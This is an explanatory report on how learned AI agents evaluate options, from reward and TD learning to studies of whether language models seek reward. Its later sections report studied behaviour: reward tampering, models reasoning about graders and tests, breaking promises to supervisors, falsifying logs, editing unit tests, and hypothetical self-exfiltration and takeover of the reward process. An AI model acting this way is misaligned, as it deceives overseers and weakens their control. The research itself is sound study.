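# How learned AI agents evaluate: reward, value and appraisal inside the model, and whether they can be specified, inspected and aligned

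## What reward, value and policy mean in a learned agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, and a training process gives the result a number, called the reward signal. The process then adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play chess and backgammon, to make robots walk and, in recent years, to turn large language models into assistants.

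Developers write the reward signal used to train an agent. Once deployed, the agent usually receives no reward, but it still has to favour some options over others, and it does so using something it learned in training. This learned evaluation might be a forecast of future reward, a set of habits that involve no forecast, or an internal state that works somewhat like an emotional reaction. Developers don't write this evaluation, so nobody can simply look it up.

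### Reward, return and value

The standard vocabulary comes from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

The *state*, s, is the information the agent uses to choose what to do. For the robot this is the battery level, high or low. The *action*, a, is what the agent does next. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. The *reward*, r, is a single number that follows each action, here +1 for every can and −3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. The *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A cautious robot might have π(recharge | low) = 0.9, meaning it goes to recharge nine times in ten when the battery is low. In modern agents the policy is a neural network, and training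 changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even if the hardware that performs it sits inside the robot's body. Their reason is that reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know a great deal about how the scoring works. (Whether reward is also what a trained agent aims at is a further question, and a contested one.)

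Rewards add up over time. The *return*, G, is the total from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This small difference is enough to make the shorter route better.

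The *value function* is the return an agent can expect from a given state, and the *action value*, or Q, is the same forecast for a given first move:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, then follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take action a, then follow π]

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen. Both quantities depend on the policy, because a state's value depends on what the agent will do once it gets there. Recharging always earns the can-collecting robot a reward of 0, but it can still have the highest Q when the battery is low, because it leads to a state where the robot can search without risk of running flat.

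In a numerical example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of −1 for bumping into the edge. Square A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a square near the edge, whose value is −1.3. The value of A is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its reward. Square B gives a reward of only 5 but moves the agent to a square whose value is 0.4, so the value of B is slightly more than its reward.

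In *Introduction* (2018), the opening chapter of the same book, Sutton and Barto liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how good one's situation is. They treat reward as primary, because without it there would be nothing for values to predict, but they say that choices are based on values. They add a qualification that matters a good deal for language models: an agent does not strictly need a value function, because its policy alone determines what it does. Some training methods try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, without ever estimating the value of a state.

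### Learning from prediction errors

How does an agent come by a value function? One way is to play each episode to the end, add up the rewards and average. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is usually more efficient, because it corrects the forecast after every step. It relies on the *TD error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is what the agent expected in the old state. The term r + γV(s′) is the reward it has just received plus the discounted forecast from the new state, s′. If the error is positive, things have gone better than the forecast, and the forecast goes up by some fraction of the error, the learning rate η:

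V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates this with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese, worth a reward of 1. Suppose the sound starts with a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and no further reward follows the cheese, so V(s′) = 0.

| Trial | Value of the sound before | Reward | TD error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
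| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The prediction error shrinks with each trial, even though the cheese is always worth the same. If the cheese fails to appear on the fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 and the value of the sound drops to about 0.44.

Values can also pass from one state to another without any reward in between. Suppose that after the third trial a light starts to come on before the sound, and γ is 0.9. When the sound follows the light there is no cheese yet, so r = 0, but the error is 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, and the light gains value. The mouse has learned to rate the light from its rating of the sound. This is efficient, but a mistake in one estimate can spread to others.

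Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to carry an error of this kind. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 1997 study of macaques in which most of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, kept their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Neuroscientists dispute part of this interpretation because dopamine also supports learning where no reward is involved. However, recent mouse experiments reported in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) have strengthened the interpretation.

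Many artificial agents put the TD error to a second use. In *actor-critic* training the policy is the actor, and a separately trained part, the critic, computes the value function. The actor picks an action, the reward and the new state come back, and the critic's forecast yields an error δ. Training then moves the critic's forecast towards what happened, exactly as with the mouse, and it also changes the actor's weights, θ:

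θ ← θ + ηδ ∇log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more probable. The update moves the weights in that direction if δ is positive and in the opposite direction if δ is negative. Murphy points out that δ here is a one-sample estimate of the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the chosen action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

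The actor and critic can be two networks or, often, one network with two outputs. After training, the actor can run without the critic, though some agents keep the critic and use its estimates to plan. If an agent has a critic, a researcher can read its forecasts directly from its output, whereas the actor does not output forecasts.

### How language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). In the terms above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy.

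Most of the training involves no reward. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Developers next fine-tune the base model on examples of requests with good responses. The task is still next-token prediction, but the model now learns the form of an answer.

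Preference training comes after that. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula turns a gap in scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(score 1 − score 2)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of one point gives about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward is therefore itself a learned evaluation, a network's prediction of what certain people would prefer, so it depends on who those people are. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow pool of labellers among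 the method's weaknesses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives the quantity that DPO pushes upwards:

σ( log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. Most versions also multiply the difference by a constant. At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the expression equals 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the expression rises to 0.8. The derivation starts from a reward, but training uses no score because the ratio between the new and old probabilities takes the reward's place. In that mathematical sense a DPO model contains a ranking of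 answers, but this doesn't establish whether the network represents one internally.

The newest stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one recipe that uses mathematics problems and instructions with verifiable constraints, and replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule. For code, the check might be a unit test.

Much of this training has no critic either. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such runs, Verma (2026) describes the popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as a way to cut costs by omitting the critic. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The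 algorithm usually rescales these differences, and training then favours the successes. If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from.

A model trained this way has never had to output a forecast of its own reward. It may still have developed one, since an estimate of whether a line of reasoning is going well would be useful for choosing whether to continue it. Any such forecast would be somewhere inside the policy, unlabelled, and researchers would have to find it.

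### Reading and changing a model's internal states

The place to look is the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it turns input into output. At each layer, each token has a long list of these numbers, which can be treated as a vector, h. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations change with every text.

A *probe* is a simple model, often a weighted sum w·h + b, that researchers train to read some quantity from these activations. To look for an expectation of success, a researcher could record activations halfway through a model's answers to mathematics problems, label each by whether the final answer was right, and fit w and b to predict the label. The researcher would then test the probe on new problems. Even if it works there, it might have picked up something simpler, such as the difficulty of the question. A working probe also shows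 only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use.

*Steering* tests whether the model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. If the model then abandons answers it would otherwise have finished, for example, the direction has some influence on that choice. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb a network, so a careful experiment also tries random vectors of the same size.

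Language models pose a particular complication because they can write as any of the countless real and invented people whose words appear in their pretraining text. The character a model is enacting at a given moment is its *persona*. Later training makes a helpful assistant the default persona, and Lambert treats the deliberate shaping of that character as a separate branch of post-training, but a prompt can still call up a different one. Suppose a model is writing the part of a burglar, and a probe for "this is going badly" activates when the police arrive. The probe may be detecting how things are going for the burglar, while the assistant's task of writing a good story is going well.

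## Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Researchers disagree about whether an agent trained with reward ends up wanting reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward, which makes reward the obvious candidate for what the trained agent wants. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this inference is a mistake and that reward is not the optimization target. Experiments on language models have only partly resolved the long dispute that followed.

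### Turner's argument

Turner wrote about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, a family that includes actor-critic training and GRPO. In these methods the reward helps set the size and direction of a change to the weights, and then has no further role. The policy usually does not receive the reward as an input. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the suggestion of pleasure.

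The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, this person thinks that it will be fun to see everyone, that the shop is nearby, and that it is time to take out a wallet. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led there more likely next time. Most of those thoughts are about pizza, friends and money. If the person had also been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened too, and the person might slowly come to care about reward as such, but nothing guarantees that the thought occurred.

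The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing trash and bins, so training teaches it to recognize and carry trash. If the robot later finds out about the button, it could press it itself, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so it has no evident motive to start. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the rooms would get dirtier.

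So an agent can collect a lot of reward without representing reward anywhere, and knowing that a network was trained by reinforcement learning is not enough to determine its goal.

Some algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would give an enormous reward. An algorithm that had the reward for every state would pass that value back, state by state, until the agent set off to get the drug. People don't behave this way because nobody samples every possible experience, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

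Turner's thesis combines claims that need different kinds of support. One is the definitional claim that learning by reinforcement does not in itself make reward an agent's goal. Another is about what a reward function expresses. Engineers often read it as a statement of how good each outcome is, whereas Turner reads it as a schedule for building up habits. For example, the designers of the can-collecting robot might add a small reward for moving towards a can just to speed up learning, although they see no value in approaching cans. The extra reward succeeds if the robot ends up collecting more cans. De Font-Reaulx holds a third view, that reward is evidence about value.

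Turner's remaining claim is an empirical prediction that agents trained this way would not come to care mainly about their reward signal. Experiments could disprove it, and someone could reject it while accepting everything else he says.

### The bandit and the pizza

A very small agent is enough to establish the point about definitions. Take a gambling machine with two levers, known as a two-armed bandit. The left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. The network has no inputs and a single weight, θ, and it chooses left with probability p = σ(θ). The simplest policy-gradient algorithm changes the weight after each pull:

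after pulling left: θ ← θ + ηr(1 − p)

after pulling right: θ ← θ − ηrp

Here r is the payoff and η is the learning rate. Left pulls earn 1 and increase θ, right pulls earn 0 and change nothing, and p climbs towards 1. If training then stops and the payoffs are swapped, the agent keeps pulling left and earning 0 indefinitely, because training increased its reward without giving it any tendency to pursue reward. Even if training resumes, recovery is slow, because left pulls now have r = 0 and produce no update. At p = 0.99, the agent pulls right and learns from it only about once in a hundred pulls.

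Critics of Turner use the same machine to argue the opposite. In their version, the network has a memory, receives the outcome of each past pull, and is trained in the same way while the payoffs swap from time to time. If the weights are then frozen and the payoffs swapped once more, the network pulls the old lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the other one.

The number of failures the network needs before it changes levers depends on the odds. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20%, and the chance that they have just been swapped is 1%. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so four failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁴ = 256. The odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 2.6 to 1 in favour, and a well-trained network changes levers. If the designer adds an input showing which lever currently pays, the network can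 learn to switch without needing any failures first.

Turner limited his argument to certain algorithms, but both cases use the same algorithm. Whether the agent responds to reward depends on what information it gets and what its training tasks require. This weakens any general prediction that policy-gradient training won't produce agents that track reward. But it doesn't show that the second network wants payoffs for their own sake. The network might be using them to learn which lever is correct, and nobody can distinguish these two possibilities on a gambling machine.

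Turner's definition of a *reward optimizer* is meant for cases where an agent can get the reward or complete the task, but not both. A reward optimizer reliably takes the reward. The pizza-eater would have to choose between the pizza without the reward and the reward without the pizza, and the robot between a tidy room with the button unplugged and a dirty room with the button pressed. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without any explicit representation of reward.

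People are an awkward test case. Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He accepts that people care about their experiences to some degree, but doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal.

### Objections

One objection is that selection would be expected to produce agents that pursue the score, since training keeps the policies that score well and engineers keep the training methods that produce the best scores. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't try to maximize the number of copies. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for approaching red things. An agent that learned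 to approach red things instead of reaching the goal would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

The evolution example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue what it was selected for. It doesn't show how likely the agent is to do so, and it is a weaker reply to the objection when an agent trains on many kinds of task. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, only the mazes reinforce its maze-solving habits, but both would reinforce a habit of working out what earns reward and then doing it. Turner raised this possibility and replied that training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. With thousands of varied tasks, though, a general strategy has the advantage of also working on tasks the agent has never seen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to predict that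 more reinforcement learning will make language models more attentive to whatever scores them.

Some systems choose actions by predicted reward because their designers built them to. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and, at each step of the search, follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

where Q is an estimate of the result and u is a bonus for moves it has explored less. A cruder example is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Turner never denied that an agent could be defined as a reward maximizer, and he had confined his argument to training without such planning. He also doubted that searching with a neural network's estimates would amount to reward optimization. There is something to this, because what AlphaZero mostly maximizes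 is a learned forecast. If someone reversed the payoffs and did no further training, the network would still steer the search towards wins, except where the search reached the end of a game and met the new payoff directly.

Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments in response to the objection that moved him most, which is about language models. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent knows nothing about reward at that stage. He asked why a robot tidying a blue room should learn to pursue reward any more than it learns to pursue blue walls. But a language model has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the grader will check this" can therefore occur from the start, and training can strengthen it. Turner says he did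 not properly understand pretraining when he made the argument.

He now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, and adds two further reasons. Pretraining text contains a stereotype of clever AIs that always seek reward, and a model might come to act it out. Developers could also easily produce the behaviour if they wanted to, starting by telling a model to put reward first.

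Turner still predicts that nobody will train a system by reinforcement learning and find that it has turned into a reward optimizer on its own. A published result would refute him if it met these conditions:

- Offered a clear choice, the system takes more reward without completing the task, over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
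- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

To also refute the separate prediction about the cause, researchers would need evidence that the system was not just acting out the stereotype, such as the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI.

The last condition in the list excludes most of what people call reward hacking. Turner complains that the term covers two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, such as by hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimization, the model's goal is the reward itself. Language models often game specifications, but a model could hard-code test answers simply because doing so worked in training, without having reward as a goal.

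### Tampering and talk about graders

The most direct evidence for Turner's empirical claim is a reward-tampering experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2024. The researchers tried to lead a model step by step to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was plainly broken.

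That rate is very low, as he had predicted. But the experiment tested only one way of pursuing reward, on a model that is now old. An agent could also care about reward and pursue it by doing whatever it expects to score well, without touching the scoring code, and counting cases of tampering would not detect this.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not be enough to tell whether they treat reward as a goal. In March 2026 OpenAI described a pattern it calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario its task presents. OpenAI studied a stage in the training of o3, a reasoning model, that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability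 tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. It also rose in tasks where the reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

The reasoning was often hard to interpret. The model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and it switched between talking about training and talking about evaluation. More metagaming did not reliably go with worse behaviour. In one task, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell during training and ended about where it started.

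Training between the end of the capabilities stage and the model's release reduced metagaming unevenly. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. On a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had found better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down the old ones. Metagaming was rare in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, appearing in about 0.03% of assistant turns.

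Even a plain statement from a model, such as "to get higher reward, I should do X", is ambiguous. Turner points out that "reward" might be loose shorthand for doing well, or the model might be repeating what it has read about AIs. The model might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Models can also represent a grader without writing about one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes both written and unwritten cases. An early snapshot of the model, asked to add a post to a business's social-media scheduler, listed what "the grader" probably checks, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic then looked for references to grading in the model's activations. It sampled 50 random tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes and used a tool called a natural language autoencoder to turn the activations at those tokens into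 short descriptions. A second model judged that the descriptions referred to grading in about 5% of episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned it. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic does not treat the figure as precise.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic tested whether such awareness affects behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that grader awareness rose during training in certain coding environments, mainly those Anthropic considered easiest to exploit. The researchers found directions for grader awareness by comparing activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations on versions of that text that mentioned a grader, then steered the model away from those directions. As a control, they used a direction from two sentences about a train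 arriving and leaving.

When grader awareness was suppressed, the model spent less time flagging small decisions as judgement calls, advertising its good conduct and saying that it had followed instructions. Its reward in those environments also fell, though its solutions stayed mostly the same. These measurements come from another version of the model, which Anthropic warns may differ in important ways from the released one. Grader awareness was also much less common in transcripts of the model's use inside the company.

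So the model's representation of a grader has some effect, at least on presentation. But steering against it only weakens the model's belief that a grader is present. To find out whether the model is following the grader, a researcher would want to keep the grader and change what the model believes the grader rewards, as the designer of the bandit could change the labels on the levers.

### The contrastive belief experiment

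Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, base their work on this idea. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. The difficulty is that a model doing what its developers intend behaves identically to one doing what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

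The simplest test for reward-seeking would be to include a grader's preference in the prompt that conflicts with the user's request. In one trial, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late snapshot of o3 answered 4. Capable models, however, tend to treat such conflicts as tests. GPT-5.5 did so and sided with the user. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which would make a reward-seeking model look loyal to users.

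The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by finetuning. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief (news articles, memos, academic papers) that presented it as an established fact about the world. The documents described what various parties wanted and never showed an AI model acting on it, because otherwise the model could simply copy the behaviour. For most of the experiments the beliefs concerned trivial matters of programming style:

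- building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop
- using double or single quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program fail at once

Instilling one belief at a time did not work, because the model could infer others from it. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law favouring comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

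The final design therefore sets the grader against another party, which might be users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and the other party wants its opposite. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the *grader gap* as a difference between two rates:

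grader gap = R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

R is how often the model's output has the feature. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is 0 if the beliefs make no net difference, and negative if the output favours the other party.

A plain rate has little room to change when a habit is already close to 0% or 100%. For comparisons across tasks, the researchers therefore use log-odds, replacing each rate R with log(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting. On that scale, going from 90% to 99% is a change of 2.4, while going from 50% to 59% is a change of less than 0.4.

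Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from the capabilities-focused o3 run. They made 36 finetuned models from each checkpoint, covering three features, six pairs of parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was paired with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to anyone mentioned in the documents would not produce this pattern. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, and mixed on two of the other evaluations.

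The promise task also gave the most striking result. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a piece of coding, and to get access it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers wrote two versions of new documents for this test. In one, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded that the model finish the task. The model broke its promise at the following rates.

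| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who ran only that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. Before the finetuning, the early checkpoint had broken its promise much more often, and the researchers suspect that documents about honesty make any model somewhat more honest, whichever party they name. This affects the absolute rates more than the difference between the two copies. In a second task, where the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the copies was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

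In one case, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that an honest answer would fail them. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

To test the method on models whose training targets were known, the team trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for each version. On the other three evaluations, the method rated the version trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

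Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Without involvement from Højmark and colleagues, it had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where the model learned to earn reward by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 points in the one that had learned to cheat. The documents about programming style never mentioned the particular ways this model cheated, so the training had apparently taught it something broader than how to edit test files. A second model, Kimi K2.5, went from 2 to 15 points after similar training. Redwood had separately formed the impression that reward-seeking was weaker in this model.

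The o3 results call for caution because they come from one training run, mostly on short programming problems, and from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't describe the released o3. Finetuning might also change a model in unintended ways. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the rise.

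### Reward for itself or as a means

These results don't refute Turner's empirical claim, but they limit it more than the evidence available in 2022 did. The o3 checkpoints represented what a grader rewards, and their behaviour depended on it more as reinforcement learning went on. The expectation that training would strengthen only thoughts about the task, and not thoughts about reward, was wrong for these models.

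But the method does not distinguish wanting reward for itself from wanting it as a means, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one model values the grader's approval for its own sake, while a second wants to avoid being changed by training and expects low scores to lead to changes. Both would write comprehensions when they believed the grader rewarded comprehensions, and break the promise when they believed it rewarded finishing. Their grader gaps could be identical. A third model that had merely learned to treat the grader's preferences as the definition of the task, with no further aim, would also look the same.

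The experiment also did not offer the choice between pizza and reward. A model that uses the grader's favourite quotation marks still delivers working code, and a model that breaks its promise does so to finish the job. Turner's conditions require a model to give up the task for the sake of the score and to interfere with how the score is computed, and these models do neither.

The difference would begin to matter when graders lose their power over the model. Højmark and colleagues note that a model seeking approval as a means has no reason to keep pleasing graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about. A model that wants approval for its own sake might keep seeking it, and in the extreme case might try to take over the process that grants it. Training against bad behaviour may not remove either motive, because it may only teach the model more about what gets rewarded.

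A further experiment could try to separate seeking reward as a means from seeking it for its own sake by changing a different belief. One copy of a model would learn that its scores will shape future training, and another that its scores go into a file nobody will ever use. If the second copy stopped following the grader, it had probably been seeking reward as a means. If it continued, it would be more likely that it sought reward for its own sake, although habit could produce the same result, as it did in the bandit agent that kept pulling the left lever.

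## Learned value functions and the choices they guide

Reward arrives after an action, so it cannot guide that action. An agent that compares its options before acting has to use something it has already learned. If the agent has a critic, the value function is the obvious candidate.

A value function also differs from a reward function in its input, which is the agent's own representation of its situation rather than whatever the designer can measure. That representation may include concepts that no designer put there. Suppose an agent that solves equations earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The reward function needs only the final answer and the answer key. The value function can score a page on which the agent has nearly isolated x above a page of aimless rearrangement, although neither page has earned any reward yet.

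A correct value function's forecasts of future reward are right on average, so the TD error averages zero in every state. The value function shouldn't equal the reward function. A learned value function's forecasts are most likely to be wrong in states the agent rarely or never met in training, and in those states the agent's evaluation and the reward can favour different actions.

### Scoring an imagined plan

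Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, bases his account of human motivation on this difference. He thinks the brain combines a form of actor-critic learning with a model of the world, which lets a person evaluate actions without performing them. He applies this account to future AI systems in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

Take someone deciding how to spend an evening, with invented numbers for the scores:

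1. The person imagines going to the gym, and the critic scores the thought at 0.3.
2. The person then imagines going to a café, and the critic scores that at 0.5. The better score keeps the second thought in place, and it starts to control what the person does.
3. The café turns out to be closed, so the reward is 0.
4. The TD error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the café plan drops to 0.25, and the next evening the gym comes out ahead.

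The reward had no effect on the first evening's choice. It only changed the scores for the next one.

Byrnes argues that this delay matters most when a plan can't be undone. His examples are an AI agent's plans to smuggle out a copy of itself and to edit its own reward function. If the critic scores such a plan highly, any correction comes after the agent has carried out the plan. Inventive plans are also least like anything in training, so the critic's forecasts about them deserve the least trust.

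A single score would not explain how innate reactions can respond to learned ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work gives the example of a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. In Byrnes's theory, the shame comes largely from the "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits evolution has mostly fixed. Those circuits have no concept of a scientist, because that concept belongs to the "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and the striatum and acquires its contents during a person's life.

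Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls *thought assessors*, connect the two. Each takes the current thought as input and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or flight from a predator. A thought assessor starts with inputs from many neurons, keeps those that improve its predictions and drops the rest. The steering subsystem can then react to the prediction without having the concept behind it. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One predicts *valence*, or how good or bad the thought is overall.

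The steering subsystem sets the final valence by combining the predictions with its own information about states such as hunger and pain, and it can override the valence predictor. For example, suppose an animal that has only ever found very salty water disgusting is now short of salt. Its valence predictor still predicts something bad, but another assessor predicts a salty taste. Because the steering subsystem has information about the shortage, it can make the thought of drinking the water attractive at once. A single value learned by TD, without that information, would not change until the animal had tasted the water at least once more.

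Some biology fits this picture. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the brain region where flies learn associations. This suggests that separate training signals for separate predictors evolved long ago, but it falls far short of showing that people have hundreds of thought assessors. The essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but acknowledges that he has not fully worked out either the biology or the algorithm. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain computes values at all in many choices, and suggest that it learns directly what to do.

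### Refusing an addictive drug

Byrnes's clearest example of a value function differing from reward is a highly addictive drug. Many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. The reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but the value function rates the plan as bad, and the person acts on the value function. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

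The actor-critic account can explain why someone refuses an addictive drug they have never taken. They have never received its reward, so no TD error has raised the value of taking it. But they associate addiction with lost jobs and broken friendships, and those thoughts already have low value. People regard such a refusal as wise, but Byrnes asks his readers to consider it from the perspective of a programmer who wrote the reward function. The agent has avoided what the programmer was rewarding, and may then have disabled the reward.

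But the case is less clean than it looks, because the reward from taking a drug is not the same as the return. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 10 once and −1 on every later day, with γ = 0.99. The return is

10 − 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 10 − 99 = −89

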